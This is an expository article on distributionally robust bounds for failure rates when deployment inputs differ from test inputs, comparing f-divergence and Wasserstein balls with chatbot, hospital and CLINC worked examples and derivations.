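# Worst-Case Failure Rates Under Bounded Distribution Shift: Divergence and Wasserstein Balls

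## The problem: testing on one distribution and deploying on another

A worst-case failure rate under bounded distribution shift is the highest failure rate a system can have on any probability distribution of inputs within a stated distance of the test distribution. The idea comes from distributionally robust optimization, a field between operations research and statistics that evaluates decisions against a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In machine learning, it can extend a test result to conditions that the test did not sample.

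Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 100,000 prompts and counts 100 failures, a rate of 1 in 1,000. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 per 1,000. All the failures are on questions about drug doses, which make up 2% of the test prompts, and the chatbot gets one in twenty of these questions wrong. A hospital then adopts the chatbot, and dose questions rise to 20% of prompts. The chatbot behaves as before on each prompt, but it now fails on 1 prompt in 100, about eight times the upper end of the interval.

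The interval is correct, but it accounts only for sampling error in drawing 100,000 prompts from one population. A sample ten times as large would just have narrowed it around that population's failure rate. A failure rate is an average over kinds of prompt, weighted by how often each kind occurs, and the test doesn't show what those weights will be in other populations.

Formal guarantees for language models share this limit. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt breaks a rule by searching the tree of possible responses, most probable first. Wadhwa and colleagues apply this method to 300 prompts drawn at random from a fixed collection that pairs ordinary requests with adversarial system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). They count a prompt as risky if the model breaks the rule on it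 with probability above 10%. On a privacy task, where the model must not reveal e-mail addresses from the leaked Enron archive, they find with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection is risky for each of five open-weight models. That figure could change with a different set of adversarial instructions, or with none. Wadhwa and colleagues restrict the guarantee to the verified weights, the prompts studied and one sampling setting, and they suggest that adopters recompute it for the prompts they will serve.

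*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the rate of a different failure, a wrong verdict by a judge. A judge here is a language model that classifies another model's responses as safe or unsafe. A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the true error rate, calculated from the error rate on a sample and a penalty for complexity. In this paper, the penalty grows with the number of bits needed to write down what the judge learned in fine-tuning. On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled prompt–response pairs, the paper's most compact adaptations give bounds between 0.169 and 0.226. A standard fine-tuning method gives a bound of 1.000, which is vacuous, meaning too high to rule out anything of interest.

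These bounds hold only while the generating model, its decoding settings, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts all stay the same. The fixed distribution can be hostile, and one of the four datasets consists entirely of jailbreak attempts. After a change, Lamb and colleagues prescribe recomputing the bounds, which takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. Someone who must decide before launch usually has no such sample. The methods that follow don't need one, but they assume a limit on how far the new distribution can lie from the old.

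### The worst-case failure rate

The reference distribution $P$ is the distribution of inputs on which the developer tested the system, and the deployment distribution $Q$ is the distribution of inputs it receives in use. The failure set $A$ contains every input on which the system fails. The failure rate $p = P(A)$ is the probability that an input drawn from $P$ lies in $A$, and the failure rate in use is $Q(A)$. A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. In that case, each input has its own probability of failure, and the failure rate is the average of these probabilities.

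Given some measure of distance $D$, the ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$ contains every distribution within distance $\rho$ of $P$. The worst-case failure rate is the highest failure rate in the ball:

$$R(\rho) = \sup\{\,Q(A) : D(Q,P) \le \rho\,\}.$$

A certificate is a computed upper bound on $R(\rho)$ that holds with stated confidence. In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) show that if the distance from $P$ to $Q$ is at most $\rho$, then the expected loss under $Q$ is at most some number $C$, which depends on $\rho$ and $P$. The expected loss is the failure rate when the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The bound is not guaranteed for a $Q$ outside the ball. Gui, Barber and Ma (2024) also note this limitation in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, and add that even when the deployment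 distribution is inside the ball, the bound can be too conservative to support a useful conclusion. How serious either problem is depends heavily on the choice of distance.

### Measuring the distance

An f-divergence measures how far the probability ratio between two distributions departs from 1. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$,

$$D_f(Q \,\Vert\, P) = \sum_x P(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right),$$

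with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. Identical distributions have ratio 1 everywhere and divergence 0. The choice of $f$ determines how heavily large ratios count. In the hospital example the ratio is 0.20/0.02 = 10 for every dose question and 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, for every other prompt, provided that the mix within each of the two kinds stays the same. The whole shift then reduces to a calculation with two outcomes.

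| Divergence | $f(t)$ | Formula | Dose questions rise from 2% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | $t \ln t$ | $\sum Q \ln (Q/P)$ | $0.20 \ln 10 + 0.80 \ln (0.80/0.98) \approx 0.298$ nats |
| Chi-square | $(t-1)^2$ | $\sum (Q-P)^2/P$ | $0.18^2/0.02 + 0.18^2/0.98 \approx 1.65$ |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12 \lvert t-1 \rvert$ | $\tfrac12 \sum \lvert Q-P \rvert$ | $\tfrac12 (0.18 + 0.18) = 0.18$ |
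| Squared Hellinger | $\tfrac12 (\sqrt t - 1)^2$ | $\tfrac12 \sum (\sqrt Q - \sqrt P)^2$ | $\approx 0.051$ |

The nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. The same change in users is 1.65 on one scale and 0.051 on another, so a radius can't be interpreted without knowing which distance it uses. Total variation is the easiest to interpret, as it is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one set of inputs. The Hellinger distance is the square root of the last entry, about 0.23 here, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

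KL divergence is not symmetric. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ in the example changes it from 0.298 to 0.153 nats. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) use the name "Kullback–Leibler ambiguity set" only for the ball with the reference distribution as the second argument, as in the table. They treat the reverse as a separate set with different statistical properties.

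Some shifts introduce inputs that have probability zero under the reference distribution $P$. Suppose 1% of prompts now arrive in a language that never occurs under $P$, and nothing else changes. The KL and chi-square divergences are then infinite, so no KL or chi-square ball of finite radius contains the new distribution, even though its total variation distance from $P$ is only 0.01. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, give this defect of KL divergence as their reason for using an optimal transport distance instead.

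Their alternative starts from a ground metric $d(x,y)$, a distance between two single inputs. The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of moving probability mass so as to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_r(P,Q) = \Big( \inf_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\big[d(x,y)^r\big] \Big)^{1/r}, \qquad r \ge 1.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a transport plan, a joint distribution with marginals $P$ and $Q$ that specifies how much mass moves from each $x$ to each $y$. If we treat the two kinds of prompt as two points, the hospital's shift moves 0.18 of the mass from one to the other. When the points are at distance 1, $W_1$ is 0.18, the same as total variation. At distance 5, $W_1$ is 0.9 and $W_2$ is larger, $\sqrt{0.18 \times 25} \approx 2.1$, because a higher order $r$ gives long moves more weight.

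An f-divergence ignores how similar two inputs are, while a Wasserstein distance depends mainly on that similarity. The failure rate therefore rises in a KL or chi-square ball when failing inputs that were already possible become more likely, and in a Wasserstein ball when inputs move a short way into the failure set. Using a Wasserstein ball requires defining a distance between prompts.

### Shift as a weak adversary

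One can read $R(\rho)$ as the result of a game. The developer fixes the system, an adversary who knows the failure set picks a distribution from the ball, and inputs are then drawn at random from that distribution. At radius 0 the adversary has no choice, and the game reduces to ordinary average-case testing. Kuhn and colleagues show that an adversary who may pick any distribution can do no better than to pick the single worst input. The failure rate is then 1 if any input fails. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a Wasserstein ball around a test sample contains every distribution once its radius reaches the greatest distance between any two possible inputs.

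Between these extremes, the adversary is stronger than chance and weaker than an attacker who writes every prompt. For the chatbot with $p = 0.001$, a total variation radius of 0.18 lets the adversary raise the failure rate to at most 0.181. Under KL divergence, the nearest distribution containing only failures is the reference distribution restricted to $A$, which is $\ln(1/p)$, or 6.9 nats, away. If a user repeatedly sends a single failing prompt, the resulting distribution is usually much further away. For a prompt with a probability of one in a billion under $P$, the distance is about 20.7 nats. A guarantee over a ball of modest radius therefore does not cover determined jailbreaking.

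The adversary can shift the distribution only so far, but it knows exactly which inputs fail and can use its entire budget to make them more likely. Hospital staff do not choose their questions to cause failures. In the example, the true failure rate after the shift is 0.01, far below the 0.181 allowed by a total variation ball of exactly the right radius. Such a gap normally arises because the guarantee covers every distribution in the ball, including many that no ordinary population of users would produce.

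### Changes in inputs, in outcomes and in the system

The hospital example is a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not. In the notation of Gui and colleagues, the test data follow $P_X \times P_{Y \mid X}$ and the deployment data follow $Q_X \times P_{Y \mid X}$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the correct response. A conditional shift changes $P_{Y \mid X}$. For example, if a regulator halves the recommended dose of a drug, the questions and the chatbot's answers may stay the same, but some answers that used to be right are now failures. A ball over pairs of inputs and correct responses, such as the one Weber and colleagues use, can include this kind of shift, which a ball over inputs alone misses.

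Neither ball covers a change in the system itself. New weights, a new system prompt or a new sampling temperature can alter the failure set while the distance between $P$ and $Q$ remains zero. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how much changes of this kind can damage conformal prediction, a procedure that returns a set of candidate answers and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, here 90%. The procedure must first be calibrated on labelled data. They kept the questions, labels and trained models fixed and varied only two inference settings, quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) and temperature (how evenly the model spreads probability over answers). They tested all twelve combinations of three quantization modes and four temperatures on eight small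 models and four benchmarks.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, average coverage was 0.902 when calibration used the deployment configuration. When it used one of the other eleven configurations, coverage averaged 0.639, and the worst gave 0.508. If omitting the correct answer counts as a failure, the failure rate rose from about 10% to 36% on average and 49% in the worst case. The inputs did not shift, so a bound over a ball of input distributions would have placed this deployment at radius 0.

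The loss of coverage varied widely. On a benchmark of commands for mobile devices, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. On DBpedia-14, a text classification task, the worst coverage in one comparison ranged from 0.220 for one model to 0.890 for another. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the configurations that would predict how severe a mismatch would be, so it is hard to see what distance could define a ball of system changes. They restored the target coverage in nearly all cases by calibrating under every configuration separately and keeping the most cautious threshold. This method produces larger answer sets and requires a list of the possible configurations in advance. In practice, a certificate based on the bounds in this field therefore applies to one system under one configuration, and changing either requires a new certificate.

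### Origins

The mathematics is older than its use on neural networks. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Robust optimization, which Allen Soyster proposed in 1973 and others revived in the late 1990s, replaced probabilities with a set of possible values and guarded against the worst of them, often too cautiously for practical use. In finance, Philippe Artzner and colleagues showed in 1999 that risk measures obeying a few natural axioms are worst-case expectations over a set of distributions. Early work in operations research defined such sets by moments like the mean and variance, which very different distributions can share. Georg Pflug and David Wozabal used a transport ball for portfolio selection in 2007, and Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced sets based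 on f-divergences in 2013. Both constructions have a radius that the analyst can shrink until only the reference distribution remains. Blanchet and Murthy applied transport balls to questions such as an insurer's probability of ruin. There, the analyst computes with a convenient model of the company's reserves but wants a bound that also holds for the true process, provided it is close enough to the model.

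## Divergence balls: how reweighting the tested inputs raises the failure rate

Solving one equation in one unknown gives the highest failure rate in an f-divergence ball around a chatbot's test distribution, even though the ball contains infinitely many distributions. The solution depends only on the test failure rate $p$, the radius $\rho$ and the choice of divergence. It doesn't depend on which inputs fail or how the system works, so the same formula applies to a language model and a spam filter.

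### Reduction to two outcomes

Suppose an adversary picks a deployment distribution $Q$ under which the system fails with probability $q = Q(A)$. Now discard everything about each input except whether the system fails on it. What remains is a distribution over two outcomes, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ under the reference distribution and $q$ and $1-q$ under $Q$. The divergence between these two is the binary divergence,

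$$d_f(q \,\Vert\, p) = p\, f(q/p) + (1-p)\, f\big((1-q)/(1-p)\big).$$

Discarding information never increases an f-divergence (the data-processing inequality), so $d_f(q \Vert p) \le D_f(Q \Vert P)$. To see why, consider the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$, whose average over the failure set, weighted by $P$, is $q/p$. Because $f$ is convex, the average of $f(Q(x)/P(x))$ over that set is at least $f(q/p)$, so the failing inputs contribute at least $p f(q/p)$ to the divergence. The same argument covers the inputs that don't fail. Every distribution in the ball therefore has a failure rate $q$ whose binary divergence from $p$ is at most $\rho$.

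The adversary can reach this limit. It multiplies the probability of every failing input by $q/p$ and the probability of every other input by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The failure rate is then $q$, and because the ratio is constant on each side, the divergence is exactly $d_f(q \Vert p)$. Hence, for any $p$ above zero,

$$R(\rho) = \max\{\, q \in [p,1] : d_f(q \,\Vert\, p) \le \rho \,\}.$$

Favouring some failing inputs over others would use up part of the radius without raising the failure rate. For the chatbot with $p = 0.001$ and a KL radius of 0.1, the worst distribution makes each failing prompt about 37 times as likely and each non-failing prompt about 4% less likely.

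Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, prove a version of this result for conformal prediction and use it to calculate how much stricter a threshold must be for prediction sets to keep their coverage throughout a ball. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, derive the same two-valued ratio by a different method, Lagrange multipliers, when they bound the probability of an extreme event such as a very large insurance claim. The binary divergence never decreases as $q$ rises from $p$, so a computer can find the answer by repeatedly halving an interval. *Minimax Quantile Bounds via Information Measures* (2026) uses the same inverse function to put an upper limit on how often any estimator can land close to the quantity it estimates.

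### The worst case for each divergence

For total variation, the binary divergence is simply $q - p$, so the worst-case failure rate is $p + \rho$. For chi-square it is

$$\frac{(q-p)^2}{p} + \frac{(q-p)^2}{1-p} = \frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)},$$

and setting this equal to $\rho$ gives $q = p + \sqrt{\rho\, p(1-p)}$. The quantity $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a yes/no failure, so the chi-square bound is the failure rate plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ standard deviations.

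For the Hellinger ball, the radius $\rho$ bounds the Hellinger distance itself, not its square, so the condition is $\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)} \ge 1 - \rho^2$. Substituting $p = \sin^2\theta$ and $q = \sin^2\varphi$ simplifies the left side to $\cos(\varphi - \theta)$, so the adversary may increase the angle by at most $\arccos(1-\rho^2)$. Expanding the sine of the new angle and squaring gives the formula in the table. For yes/no failures, the more general bound that Weber and colleagues derive from a Gram matrix reduces to this formula.

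For KL divergence, the worst-case failure rate has no closed form and has to be computed numerically. Explicit upper bounds exist, but they can be loose. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives the bound $(\rho + \ln 2)/\ln(1/p)$, which is 11.5% for $p = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0.1$, about three times the exact rate.

A simpler constraint limits the probability ratio directly. If no input becomes more than $1/a$ times as likely as it was in testing, for some $a$ between 0 and 1, the failure rate can't exceed $p/a$. Equivalently, the deployment population makes up at least a share $a$ of the tested one. Methods that protect subpopulations start from this condition.

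| Distance | Worst-case failure rate | Reaches 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $p + \rho$ | $\rho = 1-p$ |
| KL | the root $q \ge p$ of $q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \rho$ | $\rho = \ln(1/p)$ |
| Hellinger | $\left(\sqrt{p}\,(1-\rho^2) + \sqrt{1-p}\,\sqrt{1-(1-\rho^2)^2}\right)^2$ | $\rho = \sqrt{1-\sqrt{p}}$ |
| Chi-square | $p + \sqrt{\rho\, p(1-p)}$ | $\rho = (1-p)/p$ |
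| Ratio at most $1/a$ | $p/a$ | $a = p$ |

The bound stays at 1 beyond the radius in the last column. At a radius of 0.1, or a ratio of at most 10, the formulas give the following values.

| Distance | $p$ = 1 in 1,000 | $p$ = 1 in 1,000,000 | Radius at which the bound reaches 1, for $p$ = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 10.1% | 10.0% | 0.999 |
| KL | 3.7% | 1.2% | 6.9 nats |
| Hellinger | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.984 |
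| Chi-square | 1.1% | 0.03% | 999 |
| Ratio at most 10 | 1.0% | 0.001% | ratio of 1,000 |

Substitution confirms the two entries that are hardest to see from the formulas. For KL with $p = 0.001$, $q = 0.0375$ gives $0.0375 \ln 37.5 \approx 0.136$ for the failures and $0.9625 \ln(0.9625/0.999) \approx -0.036$ for everything else, a total of 0.100. For Hellinger with the same $p$, $q = 0.0297$ gives corresponding terms of 0.0054 and 0.9845, which add up to about 0.990, or $1 - 0.1^2$.

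An operator who can accept a failure rate of at most $\alpha$ anywhere in the ball can also use the formulas in reverse to find the failure rate that the system must achieve in testing. Kuhn and colleagues trace this equivalence between the two limits to papers from 2013 and 2016, and *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) tabulates the stricter test limits for chi-square, total variation and KL. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, use such limits in planning problems where a decision maker wants a guaranteed level of reward with high probability but knows the reward distribution only approximately.

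With $\alpha = 1\%$ and a radius of 0.1, the required failure rate is about 0.084% for chi-square. For KL it is roughly 1 in 6 million, and verifying a rate that low by random testing would take millions of prompts. For total variation and Hellinger, even a failure rate of zero is not low enough.

### Equal radii are not equal shifts

A radius of 0.1 permits different amounts of change on each scale, so the table doesn't show that chi-square gives the best guarantee. In the hospital example, that radius would let dose questions rise from 2% of prompts to 12% under total variation, but only to 6.4% under chi-square. A fair comparison measures the same shift on every scale.

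*Available Guardrails* (2026) describes a suitable example from CLINC, a benchmark of requests to a task-oriented assistant. Out-of-scope requests, which match none of the tasks the assistant supports, make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test mixture. If the mix within each group stays the same, we can again calculate every distance from just two outcomes, in scope and out of scope. The next table gives the distances for CLINC and the hospital, and the resulting worst-case failure rates for a system with $p = 0.001$.

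| Distance | CLINC: size of shift | CLINC: worst case | Hospital: size of shift | Hospital: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.119 | 12.0% | 0.18 | 18.1% |
| Hellinger | 0.133 | 4.7% | 0.227 | 12.0% |
| KL | 0.083 nats | 3.3% | 0.298 nats | 8.5% |
| Chi-square | 0.243 | 1.7% | 1.65 | 4.2% |
| Largest ratio | 2.91 | 0.29% | 10 | 1.0% |

Each worst case is a valid bound for the same shift, yet in both examples the highest is many times the lowest. To raise a rare failure rate, the adversary must make a tiny set of inputs much more likely. Total variation increases by the same amount for each unit of probability moved, however rare the inputs that receive it. Chi-square squares the ratio of new to old probability, so it rises steeply when probability is concentrated on rare inputs, and a cap on that ratio limits how much more likely any input can become. In the hospital,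 the actual failure rate after the shift was 1.0%. The ratio cap gives exactly this figure because all the failures were dose questions, the group that grew tenfold.

The smaller bounds require knowing more about the shift. The ratio cap applies only if no kind of prompt became more than ten times as common, and that must be established even for kinds nobody thought to count. A total variation radius requires only that no set of prompts increased its share of the total by more than 18 percentage points.

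A change in the proportions of two known groups can seriously degrade a system tuned on the old mix. *Available Guardrails* studies selective prediction, in which a system answers only when it expects to be right. When out-of-scope requests rise to 30%, a system that keeps its old rule for when to answer has a precision (the share of its answers that are correct) of only 0.753. Reweighting the calibration data to exactly match the new mix restores precision to 0.935, but the system then answers only 45.5% of requests. This repair requires knowing the new mix, but a divergence ball can be used with only a limit on how far the mix has moved.

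Several inequalities relate the scales. With $V$ for total variation and $h$ for the Hellinger distance,

$$2h^2 \le \mathrm{KL} \le \ln(1+\chi^2) \le \chi^2, \qquad V \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}, \qquad h^2 \le V \le h\sqrt{2-h^2}.$$

Pinsker's inequality gives the bound on $V$ in terms of KL, but it rules out nothing once KL reaches 2 nats, where its right side is 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $V \le \sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, stays below 1 and becomes the tighter of the two above 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). The upper bound on $V$ in terms of $h$ is sharp, according to *Sharp Inequalities for f-divergences* (2013). *Joint Range of f-divergences* (2010) shows that, for any pair of f-divergences, distributions on two outcomes essentially determine the best possible inequality.

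Converting a radius from one divergence to another gives a valid but looser bound on the failure rate. If the KL divergence is at most 0.1, the inequalities limit both total variation and the Hellinger distance to $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.224. For $p = 0.001$, the total variation formula then gives a worst-case failure rate of 22.5% and the Hellinger formula gives 11.7%, while solving the KL equation directly gives 3.7%.

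A limit on total variation does not by itself limit KL or chi-square divergence, because both can be infinite even when the total variation is small. Also limiting the probability ratio makes a bound possible. If no input's probability changes by more than a factor $R$, KL is at most $2(2+\ln R)h^2$, by a result in *Information Recovery from Pairwise Measurements* (2015). For the hospital, with $R = 10$, this bound is 0.44 nats, and the true value is 0.298. *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2018) gives the best bound on any f-divergence in terms of total variation and limits on the ratio.

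For small shifts, the scales nearly agree, up to constant factors. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that most f-divergences behave locally like chi-square. KL is then close to $\chi^2/2$, and $h^2$ is close to $\chi^2/8$. This approximation requires all the ratios to be near 1, and they are not when the adversary makes rare failures many times as likely. For the chatbot at a KL radius of 0.1, it would give a worst case of 1.5%, which is not a valid bound because the true worst case is 3.7%.

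Papers scale the same divergence differently, so the same radius can describe balls of different sizes. Cauchois and colleagues define chi-square with an extra factor of one half, so their radius of 0.1 corresponds to 0.2 here. Birghila and colleagues leave the factor of one half out of total variation, so their radius of 0.1 corresponds to 0.05 here.

### Inputs that never occurred in testing

All the shifts so far reweight inputs that were possible under the reference distribution $P$. Suppose instead that a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment traffic consists of inputs with probability zero under $P$, while the rest keeps its old proportions. KL and chi-square are then infinite, as with the new language in the earlier example, but total variation is $\varepsilon$. The Hellinger distance is also finite, at $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}}$, or about 0.07 when $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

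The two groups differ in the limit of $f(t)/t$ as the ratio $t$ grows. This limit is the amount added to the divergence for each unit of probability placed on inputs that $P$ never produces. It is infinite for KL and chi-square, so every distribution in a KL or chi-square ball is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, meaning that it gives zero probability wherever $P$ does. The limit is $\tfrac12$ for both total variation and squared Hellinger. Kuhn and colleagues list finite limits for some other divergences, including KL and chi-square with their arguments exchanged. For the new traffic described above, KL is infinite, but exchanging its arguments gives $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$.

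The scales can differ sharply, as the CLINC figures show. With out-of-scope requests at 6.25% of the evaluation pool, the KL divergence of the test mixture was 0.083 nats. If they had been 1 in 10,000 of the pool, KL would have been 1.2 nats and chi-square about 330. If there had been none, both would have been infinite. Total variation would have risen only from 0.119 to about 0.18 in either case. Even a small share of unusual requests in the test distribution therefore keeps KL finite and moderate, but chi-square can still be too large to be useful.

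KL and chi-square bounds can be very low because they assume that every type of input seen after the shift already occurs under the reference distribution $P$. If the failure rate under $P$ is exactly zero, the worst-case failure rate in a KL or chi-square ball of any finite radius is also zero. If $P$ contains no Welsh prompts, a chatbot could satisfy such a guarantee and still fail on every Welsh prompt it later receives. The bounds do allow for input types that $P$ contains but the test sample missed, though these raise a separate problem of estimation.

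Total variation and Hellinger balls allow new inputs, and in the worst case the system fails on all of them. The bound therefore can't fall below the largest share of new traffic that fits in the ball, whatever the test results. This floor is $\rho$ for total variation and $1-(1-\rho^2)^2$ for Hellinger, or 10% and 1.99% at a radius of 0.1. Birghila and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of divergences, the worst-case failure rate approaches zero as $p$ does if $f(t)/t$ grows without limit, and otherwise approaches a positive constant.

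Unless $p$ is exactly zero, excluding new inputs from the total variation ball does not change the worst case for yes/no failures, so the floor remains. If any failing input is possible under $P$, however unlikely, the adversary can move the full amount $\rho$ onto it. Kuhn and colleagues report that most work on total variation uses this restricted ball. Huber's contamination model, from robust statistics, is a slightly smaller set in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution and the rest from $P$. Its worst case is $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon$. For $p = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 10.09%, compared with 10.1% for the total variation ball with $\rho = 0.1$.

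A more useful compromise treats reweighting and novelty separately. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) does this for random perturbations of a model's input. It caps how much more likely any perturbation inside a bounded region can be than under a simple reference distribution, and adds the probability $\varepsilon$ that a perturbation falls outside the region. With a cap of $C$ on the ratio, the bound takes the form

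$$Q(A) \le C\,p + \varepsilon.$$

For the chatbot with $p = 0.001$, a cap of 10 and 1% new traffic, this gives 2%. Half of that comes from new inputs that the tests didn't cover, and the operator can reduce that half only by testing those inputs or refusing to answer them.

### Losses that are not yes or no

Some failures are worse than others, and a developer may want to bound an average loss $\ell$, such as a severity score. Two outcomes no longer suffice, but the problem still has few unknowns. Let $f^*(s) = \sup_t\{st - f(t)\}$ be the convex conjugate of $f$. The highest expected loss over distributions in the ball that introduce no new inputs is

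$$\inf_{\lambda \ge 0,\; \eta}\; \left\{ \eta + \lambda\rho + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[ f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell - \eta}{\lambda}\right)\right] \right\}.$$

This is the dual form of the problem. It replaces a search over distributions with a search over two numbers, $\lambda$ and $\eta$. The bound grows with the radius at rate $\lambda$, and $\eta$ accounts for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Every choice of the two gives a valid bound, so poor optimization can only loosen it. By the definition of $f^*$, any probability ratio $L = Q/P$ satisfies $L(\ell-\eta) \le \lambda f(L) + \lambda f^*((\ell-\eta)/\lambda)$, and averaging over $P$ makes the first term on the right at most $\lambda\rho$. Kuhn and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the best choice gives the exact worst case whenever the radius is positive. If the ball allows inputs that $P$ never produces, they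 also require $\eta$ plus $\lambda$ times the limit of $f(t)/t$ to be at least the largest possible loss, including losses on those inputs.

For KL, minimizing over $\eta$ leaves only $\lambda$, and the worst case is the minimum over $\lambda$ of $\lambda\rho + \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$. The exponential gives extreme losses great weight. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the KL worst case is finite only if such exponential averages exist, which rules out some heavy-tailed losses. The chi-square worst case requires only that the losses have finite variance. If the ratio is capped at $1/a$, the worst case is the average of the largest fraction $a$ of the losses, which finance calls conditional value-at-risk.

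Economists now use this dual to apply findings from one population to another. In *Welfare at Risk*, Lambros and Melo (2026) bound the losses of the people worst affected by a policy when the target population differs from the one studied. In their simulations, an ordinary bound can be too optimistic after such a shift, but the robust bound is valid once its radius matches the size of the shift.

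The general form also matters for a chatbot whose answers vary between runs. The loss is then each prompt's probability of failure. The two-outcome formula still gives a valid bound, but it may be too high, because an adversary that chooses prompts can't control the random sampling. For chi-square, the worst case is at most the average loss plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times its standard deviation across prompts. Suppose the hospital's chatbot fails with probability 5% on every dose question, rather than always failing on one question in twenty. Its average failure rate is still 0.001, but the variance across prompts drops from 0.000999 to 0.000049. At the hospital's chi-square radius of 1.65, the bound falls from 4.2% to 1.0%, which equals the hospital's actual failure rate. To get this lower bound, a tester would have to run prompts more than once, since they can't tell from a single run whether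 a prompt always fails or failed by chance.

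## Wasserstein balls: how far inputs lie from failure

A Wasserstein ball allows inputs to move, so the worst-case failure rate within it depends on how many inputs lie close to the failure set. Two systems that fail equally often in testing can therefore have very different worst-case failure rates.

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) uses a low-contrast copy of a photograph as its reference. It compares the copy with the original and with a version too dark to show much detail, using only the number of pixels at each of 256 grey levels. By KL divergence, the dark version is closer to the copy, at 2.33 against 5.05 for the original. By $W_1$, the original is closer, at 30.7 against 84.0. A KL ball around the copy that is large enough to contain the original must also contain the nearly useless dark image. KL divergence ignores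 how close grey levels are to each other, even though levels 100 and 101 are almost the same shade.

### The nearest inputs move first

Let $A$ be the set of failing inputs and $d(x,A)$ the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest one, which is 0 if $x$ itself fails. In a $W_1$ ball of radius $\rho$, the adversary can move probability between inputs as long as the amount moved times the distance, summed over all moves, is at most $\rho$. Moving a given amount of probability from non-failing inputs into $A$ raises the failure rate equally wherever it comes from, so the adversary does best to start with the inputs nearest to $A$ and continue to farther ones until the sum reaches $\rho$.

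The cost of moving every input within distance $u$ into the failure set is the budget function

$$h(u) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\,d(X,A)\,\mathbf{1}\{d(X,A)\le u\}\,\big].$$

Blanchet and Murthy prove that if $h$ is continuous at a distance $u^*$ where $h(u^*)=\rho$, then

$$R(\rho) = P\big(d(X,A)\le u^*\big).$$

The right side depends only on the reference distribution. It is the probability of an enlarged failure set, which contains $A$ and every point within $u^*$ of it. If $\rho$ is large enough to move every input into $A$, the worst-case failure rate is 1. For a ball of higher order $r$, the same result holds with $d^r$ in place of $d$ and $\rho^r$ in place of $\rho$. The theorem assumes that $A$ includes its boundary, but Gao and Kleywegt show that in Euclidean space the boundary doesn't affect the worst case, since the adversary can move inputs just past it.

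### An example with normal inputs

Suppose that inputs are single numbers with a standard normal distribution, and that the system fails on every input of 4 or above. The ground metric is the absolute difference $|x-y|$ and the radius is 0.01. The failure rate is then 0.0000317, or about 3 in 100,000. An input $x$ below 4 lies at distance $4-x$ from failure, so moving everything between $a$ and 4 costs

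$$\int_a^4 (4-x)\,\varphi(x)\,dx = 4\,[\Phi(4)-\Phi(a)] - [\varphi(a)-\varphi(4)],$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function.

| Enlarged failure set | Distance $u$ | Cost $h(u)$ | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and above | 0 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 3 and above | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.13% |
| 2.5 and above | 1.5 | 0.0073 | 0.62% |
| 2.41 and above | 1.59 | 0.0100 | 0.79% |
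| 2 and above | 2 | 0.0370 | 2.3% |

At $a = 2.411$ the two terms of the formula are 0.0317 and 0.0217, which differ by the budget of 0.0100. The worst-case failure rate is therefore about 0.8%, roughly 250 times the rate in testing. The adversary moves fewer than 1 input in 100, by an average of 1.26. Birghila and colleagues apply the same result to large insurance claims, where the worst case is equivalent to lowering the threshold above which a claim counts as large.

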